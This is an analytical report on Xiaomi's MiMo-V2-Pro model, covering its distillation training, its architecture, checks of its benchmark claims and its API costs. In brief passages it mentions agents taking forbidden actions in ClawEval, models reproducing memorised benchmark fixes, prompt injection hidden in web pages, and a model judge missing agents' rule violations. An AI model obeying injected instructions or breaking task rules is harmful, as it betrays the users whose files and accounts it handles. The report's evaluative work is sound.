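Improving one skill in this way can damage others, so Xiaomi trained separate specialist versions of Flash and used them as teachers for a single final model. It calls the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, writes an answer, and the relevant teacher scores every token:

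token score = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 10% chance and the teacher would have given it 40%, the score is log 4, or about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 2.5%, the score is −1.4. Xiaomi can also add a reward for the final result. The token scores show which steps were good, whereas a failed test after fifty steps doesn't by itself show where things went wrong.

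The Flash report's results only partly support its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub problems, the student improved from 67.8 to 73.4, close to the teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student scored 45.4 and the teacher 51.7. The student's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

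Xiaomi used the same three stages for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so it very probably used them for MiMo-V2-Pro, which came between the two. But that model's launch pages don't mention teachers or distillation.

### Luo Fuli's reasons for the design

Luo claims that the team's early design decisions proved useful once the industry turned to agents. This is plausible because an agent accumulates a long history and produces many short outputs, so it benefits from a small cache and fast generation.

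Xiaomi had also given much the same reasons before the launch. The Flash report, published in January, said the design was for agents and long reasoning, and that handling long contexts had to be fast and accurate. Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.5 Series Inference Full-Link Optimization* traces that goal to the start of work on MiMo-V2. In *From Thinking to Doing*, a Xiaomi talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July, Zhang also connected hybrid attention with keeping agents stable over thousands of steps at a reasonable cost.

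*Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, which appears to be a machine-written summary of an interview with Luo, gives a more specific reason. It says the team considered multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing each cache entry, but rejected it because it already balances computation against memory, which would leave little spare computation for checking drafted tokens. It also says that Luo discovered OpenClaw only around the Lunar New Year in February, when MiMo-V2-Pro was already in training. If that is accurate, OpenClaw could have influenced the later training but not the choice of attention. The argument about attention is technically plausible, but a summary of this kind is weak evidence of what Luo said.

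### What Xiaomi left out

Xiaomi's two launch pages give the main dimensions of MiMo-V2-Pro and leave out most of what an engineer would need to reproduce or audit it. The other two models fill many of the gaps, with varying reliability:

| | MiMo-V2-Pro, as disclosed at launch | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Over 1 trillion | 309 billion | 1.02 trillion |
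| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion | 42 billion |
| Experts per layer | Not given | 256, of which 8 used | 384, of which 8 used |
| Stated local-to-global ratio | 7:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 |
| Local and global layers | Not given | 39 and 9 | 60 and 10 |
| Window of local layers | Not given | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Drafting modules | "A lightweight MTP layer" | 3 | 3 |
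| Training text | Not given | 27 trillion tokens | 27 trillion tokens |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on varied agent frameworks | Fine-tuning, specialist teachers, distillation | Fine-tuning, specialist teachers, distillation |

The 128-token window is the safest of these inferences, since Xiaomi used it in the models before and after MiMo-V2-Pro and kept it in MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The number of experts is nearly as safe, because 384 experts closely match the trillion-parameter total. The amount of training text is less certain, because two models can share a base and still differ in how much additional text they were trained on.

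The launch pages also don't describe where the training data came from, how much computing power Xiaomi used or what it did to make the model safe to use on people's files. VentureBeat pointed out that without public parameters, a company's security team could not inspect the model and would have to rely on monitoring its behavior.

A team that needs to inspect a model can download MiMo-V2.5-Pro instead, but its findings may not apply to MiMo-V2-Pro. The GraphWalks results show that two models with almost the same published dimensions can behave very differently.

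## Checking Xiaomi's performance claims

At launch, Xiaomi claimed that MiMo-V2-Pro was better at coding than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 as a general agent, and eighth in the world on an independent index. The index ranking came from an outside tester, but the other two claims relied on benchmarks that Xiaomi selected and on the opinions of its engineers and early users. Outside tests mostly show that the model is strong but slightly behind the leaders, and they don't support the claim that it codes better than Sonnet.

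### Two launch pages and two versions of Sonnet

On its main launch page, Xiaomi wrote that the model's coding ability "surpasses Claude 4.6 Sonnet". Xiaomi is more careful in its developer documentation, where it puts the model's benchmark results for coding, general agent work and tool use "in the same tier" as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. There, it claims the model beats Sonnet 4.6 only in "overall hands-on experience".

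According to the two pages, MiMo-V2-Pro's benchmark scores were about level with those of Sonnet 4.5, while people who tried the model preferred it to Sonnet 4.6, the next version. Xiaomi gave few details about those people. It said its own engineers found the model close to Opus 4.6 in planning and code style, but did not say how many took part or whether they knew which model they were using.

Xiaomi's other comparisons also used slightly outdated models. Its tables include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were already available and appeared in an independent comparison two days later.

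### PinchBench and its 23 errands

PinchBench tests how well a model works inside OpenClaw. Xiaomi reported an average score of 81.0 for MiMo-V2-Pro, just below Opus 4.6 (81.5) and above Sonnet 4.6 (79.2), GPT-5.2 (77.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (67.7).

PinchBench comes from Kilo, a Xiaomi launch partner that also makes an OpenClaw product. At the time it had 23 tasks, according to Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*. Most are office errands, such as creating a calendar entry, declining a meeting by email, summarizing a PDF or sorting messages by urgency. One task only checks that the agent can reply with a greeting, and two require the agent to write a Python program. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about coding, although Kilo describes it as a test of coding agents.

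Kilo grades some tasks with a program that checks the agent's files and actions. For others, Claude Opus scores the result against written criteria, and some tasks use both methods. Opus is also one of the models being tested, so Anthropic's models may have gained a little if Opus gives higher scores to writing like its own.

With so few tasks, small differences mean almost nothing. If every task counts equally, Opus's half-point lead over MiMo-V2-Pro equals about a ninth of one task, and the 4.5-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.2 equals one task.

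In *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, Kilo Code itself later listed serious faults in this version. Grading sometimes began before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without any warning. At least one task was nearly impossible. The leaderboard also didn't account for how many tasks a model had attempted, so a perfect score on one easy task would have beaten 94.8% on all 23. The new version has 148 tasks and shows how much a model's results vary.

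None of these faults is specific to MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi doesn't state on its page who ran the tests or how many times. The scores are reasonable evidence that the model could handle routine OpenClaw jobs about as well as its rivals, but they can't show which of the top four was best.

### ClawEval and the difference between one success and three

ClawEval is a harder and better-documented test. Xiaomi reported 61.5 for MiMo-V2-Pro, 66.3 for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and 50.0 for GPT-5.2. Sonnet was also ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro, but in the text beside the table Xiaomi mentioned only that its model was approaching Opus.

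The Decoder mistakenly gave the PinchBench scores as ClawEval scores in its text, which made MiMo-V2-Pro look half a point behind Opus on ClawEval, the harder test. In the same article, it gave GPT-5.2's ClawEval score as 59.6 when discussing Xiaomi's companion model. If that score is right, MiMo-V2-Pro led GPT-5.2 by about 2 points instead of 11.5.

In a later article, The Decoder called ClawEval Xiaomi's own benchmark. This appears to be a mistake, since *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) lists only Peking University and the University of Hong Kong as affiliations and acknowledges only Chinese public research funds, though this doesn't rule out informal ties to Xiaomi.

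The benchmark has 300 tasks: 161 general workflows, 101 tasks with images, video or visual design, and 38 conversations in which a simulated client reveals important information gradually. The agent works in an isolated environment. The researchers record its actions, the logs of the services it uses and the files it leaves behind, so an agent can't get credit for work it only claims to have done. They score each attempt as follows:

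score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1

Completion is how much of the task the agent finishes. Robustness is how well it recovers when a tool fails. Safety is a multiplier that falls to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action. Suppose α is 0.8 and an agent completes 90% of a task and recovers from half the tool failures. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. If it also sent an email it had been told not to send, it would score zero.

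Each model attempts every task three times. Pass@3 is the share of tasks it passes at least once, and Pass^3 is the share it passes all three times. A model with a 90% chance of passing a task would almost certainly pass at least once in three attempts, but would pass all three only 73% of the time. Pass^3 matters more to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

Ye and colleagues published these results for the 199 general and conversation tasks:

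| Model | Average score | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 77.0 | 76.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 40.2 |

MiMo-V2-Pro did well for a newcomer. It was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Pass^3 and far ahead of the DeepSeek model then available. Its average score in the conversations was 81.0, second to Sonnet's 81.9.

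Whether the model was "approaching Opus 4.6" depends on the measure. The two models' average scores are 3.4 points apart, but their Pass^3 scores differ by 12.6 points, or about 25 of the 199 tasks. Xiaomi didn't identify the measure on its launch page, but the scores there are much closer to the paper's Pass^3 results than to its averages, and Xiaomi used Pass^3 for the next model in the series. If it also used Pass^3 in March, the gap to Opus grew from 4.8 points at launch to 12.6 in the paper, perhaps because the tasks or settings had changed.

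The researchers also left tool failures switched off for these results. When they made tools fail at random in a separate test of other models, Pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points while Pass@3 hardly changed. MiMo-V2-Pro would therefore probably score lower than its 57.8 with unreliable tools.

### SWE-bench Verified and the claim to beat Sonnet

The best-known coding benchmark at the time was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before a human fixed it, then writes a change without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests for the fix succeed and nothing else breaks.

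The Decoder reported scores of 78.0% for MiMo-V2-Pro, 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, or 390, 398 and 404 of the 500 problems. These scores are weak evidence against Xiaomi's claim. Chance alone could move a score of 78% by about 3.6 points in either direction, so a difference of eight problems doesn't establish that Sonnet was better, much less that MiMo-V2-Pro was.

By then, SWE-bench Verified had also lost much of its value as a benchmark. On February 23, less than a month before Xiaomi's launch, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company, which had helped create the benchmark in 2024, had stopped reporting scores on it.

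OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details the task never mentioned. A solution could pass one test only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the model would have had to guess. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

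Those faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, only a few points above Opus 4.6. At that level, a higher score may come from guessing what a faulty test requires.

It may also come from memory. The problems and their solutions are public, and many developers train on public code. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash small hints about some tasks, and all three reproduced details of the original problem or its fix. In one case, GPT-5.2 repeated the exact fix. OpenAI didn't test any of Xiaomi's models, so it is unclear how much they had memorized. Memorization was a risk, though, because Xiaomi had trained the previous model, MiMo-V2-Flash, on many problems from GitHub.

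Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. Scores also had little room left to improve. Xiaomi promoted its next model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, as a major advance in coding, but according to Xiaomi's model card it scored 78.9%, less than a point more than MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but after another audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

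Code Arena, a leaderboard for web development tasks, gives a similar impression of the model. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported a score of 1436 for MiMo-V2-Pro, which put Xiaomi sixth among developers. Anthropic led with 1548. The report didn't give Sonnet 4.6's score.

### A doubtful 86.7 on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench measures how well an agent completes jobs on a command line, such as repairing a database or configuring a web server. VentureBeat reported that MiMo-V2-Pro scored 86.7 on version 2.0, citing Xiaomi's charts. Xiaomi published its full benchmark table only as an image, and the text of its two launch pages doesn't mention Terminal-Bench, so the figure depends on VentureBeat having read the image correctly.

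The score of 86.7 for MiMo-V2-Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is probably wrong. LayerLens' *Xiaomi MiMo-V2 Evaluation*, a set of tests by a company that sells model evaluations, gives the model 42.5% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 45.0% for GPT-5.4 and 58.8% for Opus 4.6. Dataconomy (2026) reprinted a score of 40.9% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which used a harder selection of tasks. Neither test exactly matches version 2.0, but differences between versions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Xiaomi also had good reason to advertise a score of 86.7, which would have been far above LayerLens' result for Opus, but it claimed only to be approaching Opus.

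LayerLens reports results out of 6,400, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/80, so it probably used 80 tasks and counted each one many times. Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 89 tasks, which suggests that LayerLens ran an older version. If there were 80 tasks, MiMo-V2-Pro solved two fewer than GPT-5.4 and two fewer than Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2-Flash, a smaller and older model. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, but Opus's lead of 13 tasks is less likely to be.

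### What Artificial Analysis measured

The most useful outside results from March are in Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), dated March 20. The firm gave MiMo-V2-Pro 49 on its Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks of office work, coding, factual knowledge, scientific reasoning and other skills. That was a clear improvement on MiMo-V2-Flash, which had scored 41. GLM-5 scored 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 47.

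One of the ten benchmarks, GDPval-AA, uses tasks that professionals wrote to resemble their own work. A grader compares two models' results for the same task, and Artificial Analysis converts many such comparisons into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model's expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) ÷ 400)).

MiMo-V2-Pro had a rating of 1426 and Sonnet 4.6 had 1633, so by this formula a grader would prefer MiMo-V2-Pro's work about 23% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's claim that the model was better than Sonnet 4.6 in overall experience, though Xiaomi's users were mostly programmers and GDPval-AA covers many other kinds of work. GPT-5.4 was further ahead, with 1667. MiMo-V2-Pro had the highest rating of any Chinese model, but it would be expected to win only 53% of comparisons with GLM-5, which had a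 rating of 1406.

Artificial Analysis measured the GDPval-AA rating itself. VentureBeat presented the rating as Xiaomi's internal data and wrote that Artificial Analysis had verified it, but there was only one result.

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can answer difficult factual questions and declines those it can't. The score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. MiMo-V2-Pro scored +5, compared with +2 for GLM-5, +14 for Opus 4.6 and +33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

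Its hallucination rate was 30%, down from 48% for MiMo-V2-Flash. This doesn't mean that 30% of its answers were false. The rate is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If c is the percentage of correct answers and partial answers are ignored, the two published figures give

c − 0.30 × (100 − c) = 5, so c ≈ 27.

The model therefore answered about 27% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and declined the other 51%. When it answered, it was wrong about 45% of the time. The questions are deliberately hard, so its answers to everyday questions should be more reliable. But a company that reads "30%" as the chance of a false answer would underestimate the risk of error on obscure subjects.

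MiMo-V2-Pro beat Sonnet 4.6 on only one of the four benchmarks with published scores for both:

| Benchmark | MiMo-V2-Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 81.0 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 77.0 | Xiaomi |
| ClawEval, launch figures | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 50.0 | Xiaomi |
| ClawEval, Pass^3 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 70.4 | Not tested | Ye and colleagues |
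| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 | Not given | The Decoder |
| GDPval-AA | 1426 | 1633 | Not given | Not given | Artificial Analysis |

The exception was PinchBench, where the difference was less than half a task.

### Seventh, eighth or tenth in the world

Sources give different ranks for MiMo-V2-Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis itself put the model tenth, Xiaomi put it eighth and The Decoder put it seventh. VentureBeat gave both tenth and eighth place in the same article.

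The list changes whenever a new model appears, but this probably doesn't explain the difference between Xiaomi's claim of March 18 and the Artificial Analysis post of March 20. VentureBeat's March 18 article already gives tenth place, though the site may have updated it later.

The discrepancy more likely comes from different ways of counting. Artificial Analysis can list one model several times, with a score for each amount of reasoning, and it lists variants such as GPT-5.2 Codex separately. If nine entries were ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro and two of them were variants of models already counted, it would rank tenth among entries but eighth among distinct models. Leaving out one more variant, or a model with the same rounded score, would make it seventh. Neither Xiaomi nor The Decoder explained its method.

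Sources also disagree about the model's ranking within China. Xiaomi claimed second place, and Artificial Analysis placed it just behind GLM-5, which is consistent with that claim. The Decoder put both GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7 ahead of it, which would make it third. MiniMax-M2.7 may have been added to the list between the two counts, but that would have lowered MiMo-V2-Pro's world ranking, so it doesn't explain the rise to seventh.

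The score is more informative than any of the ranks. GLM-5 scored 50, GPT-5.2 Codex and MiMo-V2-Pro both scored 49, and Grok 4.20 Beta scored 48. With models this close together, a one-point change could move a model several places.

### Other outside tests

LayerLens also compared MiMo-V2-Pro with MiMo-V2-Flash on six other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | MiMo-V2-Pro | MiMo-V2-Flash |
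|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| AGIEval, English | Questions from standardized exams | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| AGIEval, Chinese | Questions from standardized exams | 90.4% | 76.2% |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| BIRD-CRITIC | Database queries | 28.3% | 28.0% |

The larger model was much better at mathematics and exam questions but barely better at following instructions or writing database queries. A developer with a simple, well-defined task might have noticed little difference.

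LayerLens' comparison with GPT-5.4 is less useful. GPT-5.4 scored only 16.7% on AIME 2025, but LayerLens tested it without extended reasoning and acknowledged that this explained the gap.

Dataconomy reprinted scores from Artificial Analysis, including 87% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 60.7% on a test of reasoning over long documents. The documents in that test total about 100,000 tokens, so the score doesn't contradict Xiaomi's later report that performance collapsed on much longer inputs. Dataconomy also lists a score of 283% on another test, evidently a misprint for 28.3%.

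### No dedicated safety test

No outside organization appears to have published a dedicated safety evaluation of MiMo-V2-Pro. The closest substitute is ClawEval, which has 125 rules against particular actions across 86 tasks. An agent that breaks a rule gets no points for that attempt. But the main results don't separate these attempts from ordinary failures, so MiMo-V2-Pro's score of 57.8 doesn't show how often it broke the rules, if at all.

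ClawEval also doesn't measure some of what matters most for an agent with access to private files. VentureBeat warned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. No one has published a measurement of how often MiMo-V2-Pro obeyed such instructions. VentureBeat called the 30% hallucination rate "a defensive boon", but a model can decline to answer when it lacks the information and still follow a malicious command.

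A team running its own trial would have needed more than a transcript to judge safety. Checking the agent's commands against a list of forbidden ones is safer than asking another model whether the agent behaved well. When Ye and colleagues gave a model the full transcripts of agents' work and asked it to find violations, it missed 12 of the 27 that their automatic rules had caught across five models.

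Probably no one outside Xiaomi can fill this gap anymore. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists the model as deprecated, with no public API, and Xiaomi never published its parameters.

### Where MiMo stands now

Xiaomi's strongest general model is now MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it released in September 2026 and published for anyone to download. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* gives it 46 on the Intelligence Index, three points less than MiMo-V2-Pro had in March. The lower score does not mean the model is worse, because the September score comes from version 4.3.2 of the index, which has different and harder tests than version 4.0, used in March.

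Other models' scores fell as Artificial Analysis revised its index. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8 on June 7, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), but 26 on version 4.3 in September. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61.4 to 56 within days in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that version 4.3 also recalculated the Elo ratings used in the index.

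A fair comparison has to use scores from about the same version. The newsletter archive The Code preserves a post with the leading results on version 4.3, and Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, gives several from the time of Xiaomi's release:

| Model | Developer | Score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | About 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 |
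| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | **Xiaomi** | **46** |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 30 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 26 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's statement that the model was four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from version 4.3.2 or around the time of that version, so a difference of a point or two between them and the others may not mean much.

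On this scale, Xiaomi gained 20 points in one release. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored seven points below the leader and above every other open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. It also scored 16 points above Sonnet 4.6, which Xiaomi had claimed to beat in March. Xiaomi attributed much of the progress to more reinforcement learning, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026).

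The table is about two months old. Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Neon in November, and Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0 of its index. The new version drops GDPval-AA and adds FrontierCode 2.0, a test of software engineering in open-source projects, so its scores can't be compared with MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46 either.

Xiaomi has continued to replace its models quickly. It shut down the MiMo-V2.5 models on October 21, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). TecStudio's *Xiaomi MiMo libera modelo UltraSpeed para assinantes Pro e Max* (2026) reported that in November Xiaomi gave some subscribers temporary access to a version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which the company says produces text up to 20 times as fast. Luo Fuli has also announced MiMo-V3, which will have a new architecture intended to make long inputs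 cheaper, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026).

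## Working out what MiMo-V2-Pro costs against its rivals

At launch, Xiaomi claimed in its developer documentation that MiMo-V2-Pro's API pricing was "only one-fifth" that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. For a typical agent job, the claim is about right for Opus, but MiMo-V2-Pro cost about a third as much as Sonnet and more than half as much as GPT-5.2. Several Chinese rivals were cheaper than MiMo-V2-Pro.

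### Launch prices and the "one-fifth" claim

Developers pay one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens, which include the hidden reasoning a model writes before its answer. Most also get a discount on input that the provider has recently processed and stored in a cache. Xiaomi listed its own and Anthropic's prices side by side on its launch page, and the prices for GPT-5.2 are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*. All are in dollars per million tokens:

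| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro, up to 256K | $1.00 | $3.00 | $0.20 | Temporarily free |
| MiMo-V2-Pro, 256K to 1M | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.40 | Temporarily free |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $0.175 | No charge listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.30 | $3.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $6.25 |

Xiaomi put MiMo-V2-Pro's price at "one-fifth" that of both Claude models, without distinguishing input from output. The figure is exact for Opus input ($1 against $5) and Sonnet output ($3 against $15). Xiaomi understated its price advantage on Opus output, which cost more than eight times as much as MiMo's, and overstated it on Sonnet input, which cost only three times as much.

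The claim is least accurate for cached input. MiMo's price for a cache read was two-fifths of Opus's, two-thirds of Sonnet's and slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. Agents read most of their input from the cache, so the omission of cache prices mattered for the developers Xiaomi was trying to attract.

### How caching works

Because agent frameworks resend the history of a task at every step, the provider has already processed most of each new prompt. Caching saves it from doing that work again:

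1. The provider processes the first prompt and stores the model's keys and values for it. This is a cache write.
2. The next prompt begins with the same text and adds the latest step at the end.
3. The provider loads the stored results for the part that matches, which is a cache read, and processes only the new text.

The match has to start at the first token. If a framework puts the current time at the top of its instructions, each prompt differs from the previous one almost from the start, so the provider has to process everything again at full price.

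According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a write costs 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, a read costs a tenth of the input price. The five-minute option therefore saves money after one read, because 1.25 + 0.1 is less than the 2 it would cost to send the text twice at the normal price. Xiaomi waived the write charge but set its read price at a fifth of the input price, a smaller discount than Anthropic's.

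Short cache storage times can be expensive for people who work alongside an agent. If a programmer builds up a 200,000-token session with Opus and then takes a ten-minute break, the next request has to write the history to the cache again, which costs $1.25 instead of the $0.10 it would cost to read it. The May 22 version of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) gives no storage time for MiMo.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching in 500 agent sessions on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that it reduced costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. The study didn't include MiMo, but its range is a reasonable check on the example below.

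### The cost of one agent job

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 40 steps, with an average prompt of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output per step. It uses 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens in total. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, the provider charges for 1.6 million cached tokens and 400,000 new ones. On MiMo-V2-Pro, the job costs

0.4 × $1 + 1.6 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $3 = $0.84.

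On Opus, with the new tokens charged at the five-minute write price, it costs

0.4 × $6.25 + 1.6 × $0.50 + 0.04 × $25 = $4.30.

The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total | Compared with MiMo | Total without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | $0.40 | $0.32 | $0.12 | **$0.84** | | $2.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.70 | $0.28 | $0.56 | **$1.54** | 1.8 times | $4.06 |
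| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.50 | $0.48 | $0.60 | **$2.58** | 3.1 times | $6.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.50 | $0.80 | $1.00 | **$4.30** | 5.1 times | $11.00 |

MiMo's total cost is almost exactly a fifth of Opus's, so Xiaomi's figure is correct for this job if the comparison is with Opus. A developer switching from GPT-5.2 would have saved 45%, a worthwhile saving but much less than the launch publicity suggested.

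MiMo's free cache writes made only a small difference to the cost. If Xiaomi had charged 1.25 times the input price for them, as Anthropic did, the job would have cost $0.94.

An uninterrupted session might get much more than 80% of its input from the cache. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, recorded 96.3% when running Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 on coding tasks. At that rate, the example job would cost about $0.58 on MiMo and $2.43 on Opus, making Opus 4.2 times as expensive instead of 5.1. Better caching reduces MiMo's price advantage over Claude because Anthropic gave a larger discount on cached text.

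### What happens above 256K

Xiaomi set the price tier by the length of a request's input. Its price list seems to apply the higher rates to the entire request, including the output, not just to the tokens above the limit. If so, a prompt of 250,000 new tokens with a 1,000-token answer costs $0.253, while a prompt 8% longer, at 270,000 tokens, costs $0.546 with the same answer, more than twice as much.

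If the example job consisted of about seven very long prompts instead of 40 shorter ones, every request would be above the limit and the job would cost $1.68 on MiMo. It would still cost $4.30 on Opus, because Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge for long prompts on Opus and Sonnet, as it announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. MiMo would cost 39% as much as Opus and 65% as much as Sonnet.

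Such surcharges were still common. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted on March 13 that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. But MiMo-V2-Pro's higher prices were poor value, because they applied to lengths where the model already performed poorly in Xiaomi's own GraphWalks test.

Summarizing the history before it reaches 256K is usually cheaper than continuing. Suppose an agent has already passed that point and has 300,000 cached tokens, which cost $0.12 to read at every step. Generating a 5,000-token summary from them costs $0.15. If the agent then continues with 50,000 tokens, the first step costs $0.05 and each later one costs $0.01, not counting the tokens that the new steps add. Summarizing is cheaper overall by the second step, provided the summary includes everything the agent needs.

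### The cost of running the Artificial Analysis index

Token prices don't show how many tokens a model will use, so Artificial Analysis published the cost of running each model through its full Intelligence Index. The run cost $348 for MiMo-V2-Pro, $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $2,486 for Opus 4.6.

MiMo-V2-Pro produced 77 million output tokens on the index, about 70 million of them reasoning. At $3 per million, the output cost $231, which leaves $117 for input. These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the gap came from prices and how much from the number of tokens:

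- At Opus's prices, MiMo's tokens would have cost 77 × $25 + 117 × $5 = $2,510. That is within 1% of Opus's actual bill, so nearly all of the difference between the two models came from price.
- At GPT-5.2's prices, they would have cost 77 × $14 + 117 × $1.75 = $1,283. GPT-5.2's actual bill was 80% higher, so it must have used many more tokens.

The estimates assume that Artificial Analysis paid the lower-tier price for all of MiMo's input and got no cache discount. The conclusion about GPT-5.2 doesn't depend on those assumptions, because its bill was 6.6 times MiMo's while none of its prices was more than 4.7 times as high. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", its highest reasoning setting, and Opus at maximum effort, so developers using lower settings would have paid less.

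The index is also the most likely source of the claim in VentureBeat's launch article that MiMo-V2-Pro cost "around a seventh or sixth" as much as leading American models. MiMo's bill was 1/7.1 of Opus's and 1/6.6 of GPT-5.2's, and the article repeats "roughly 1/7th" immediately after giving the three costs. VentureBeat's price table is a less likely source, because it adds the price of a million input tokens to that of a million output tokens, which makes Opus 7.5 times as expensive as MiMo but GPT-5.2 only 3.9 times as expensive. That sum would suit a job with equal input and output, but the agent in the example reads 50 tokens for every one it writes.

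"One-seventh" and "one-fifth" can both be reasonable figures for Opus because the two kinds of job differ in how much of the bill comes from output, where MiMo had its largest price advantage. Output made up two-thirds of MiMo's bill on the index but only a seventh for the agent job. Someone who asks a model questions that need a lot of reasoning should expect savings closer to those on the index.

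Differences in token use mattered among Chinese models too. Zhipu's GLM-5 had the same input price as MiMo-V2-Pro and cost only 20 cents more per million output tokens. But it used 109 million output tokens, which alone would have cost about $349 at list price, as much as MiMo's entire run. Kimi K2.5 used 89 million output tokens.

Such differences can make the model with lower token prices cost more to use. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research that found this in about a third of 336 comparisons between two models on particular tasks.

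### Retries, failures and the price of checking

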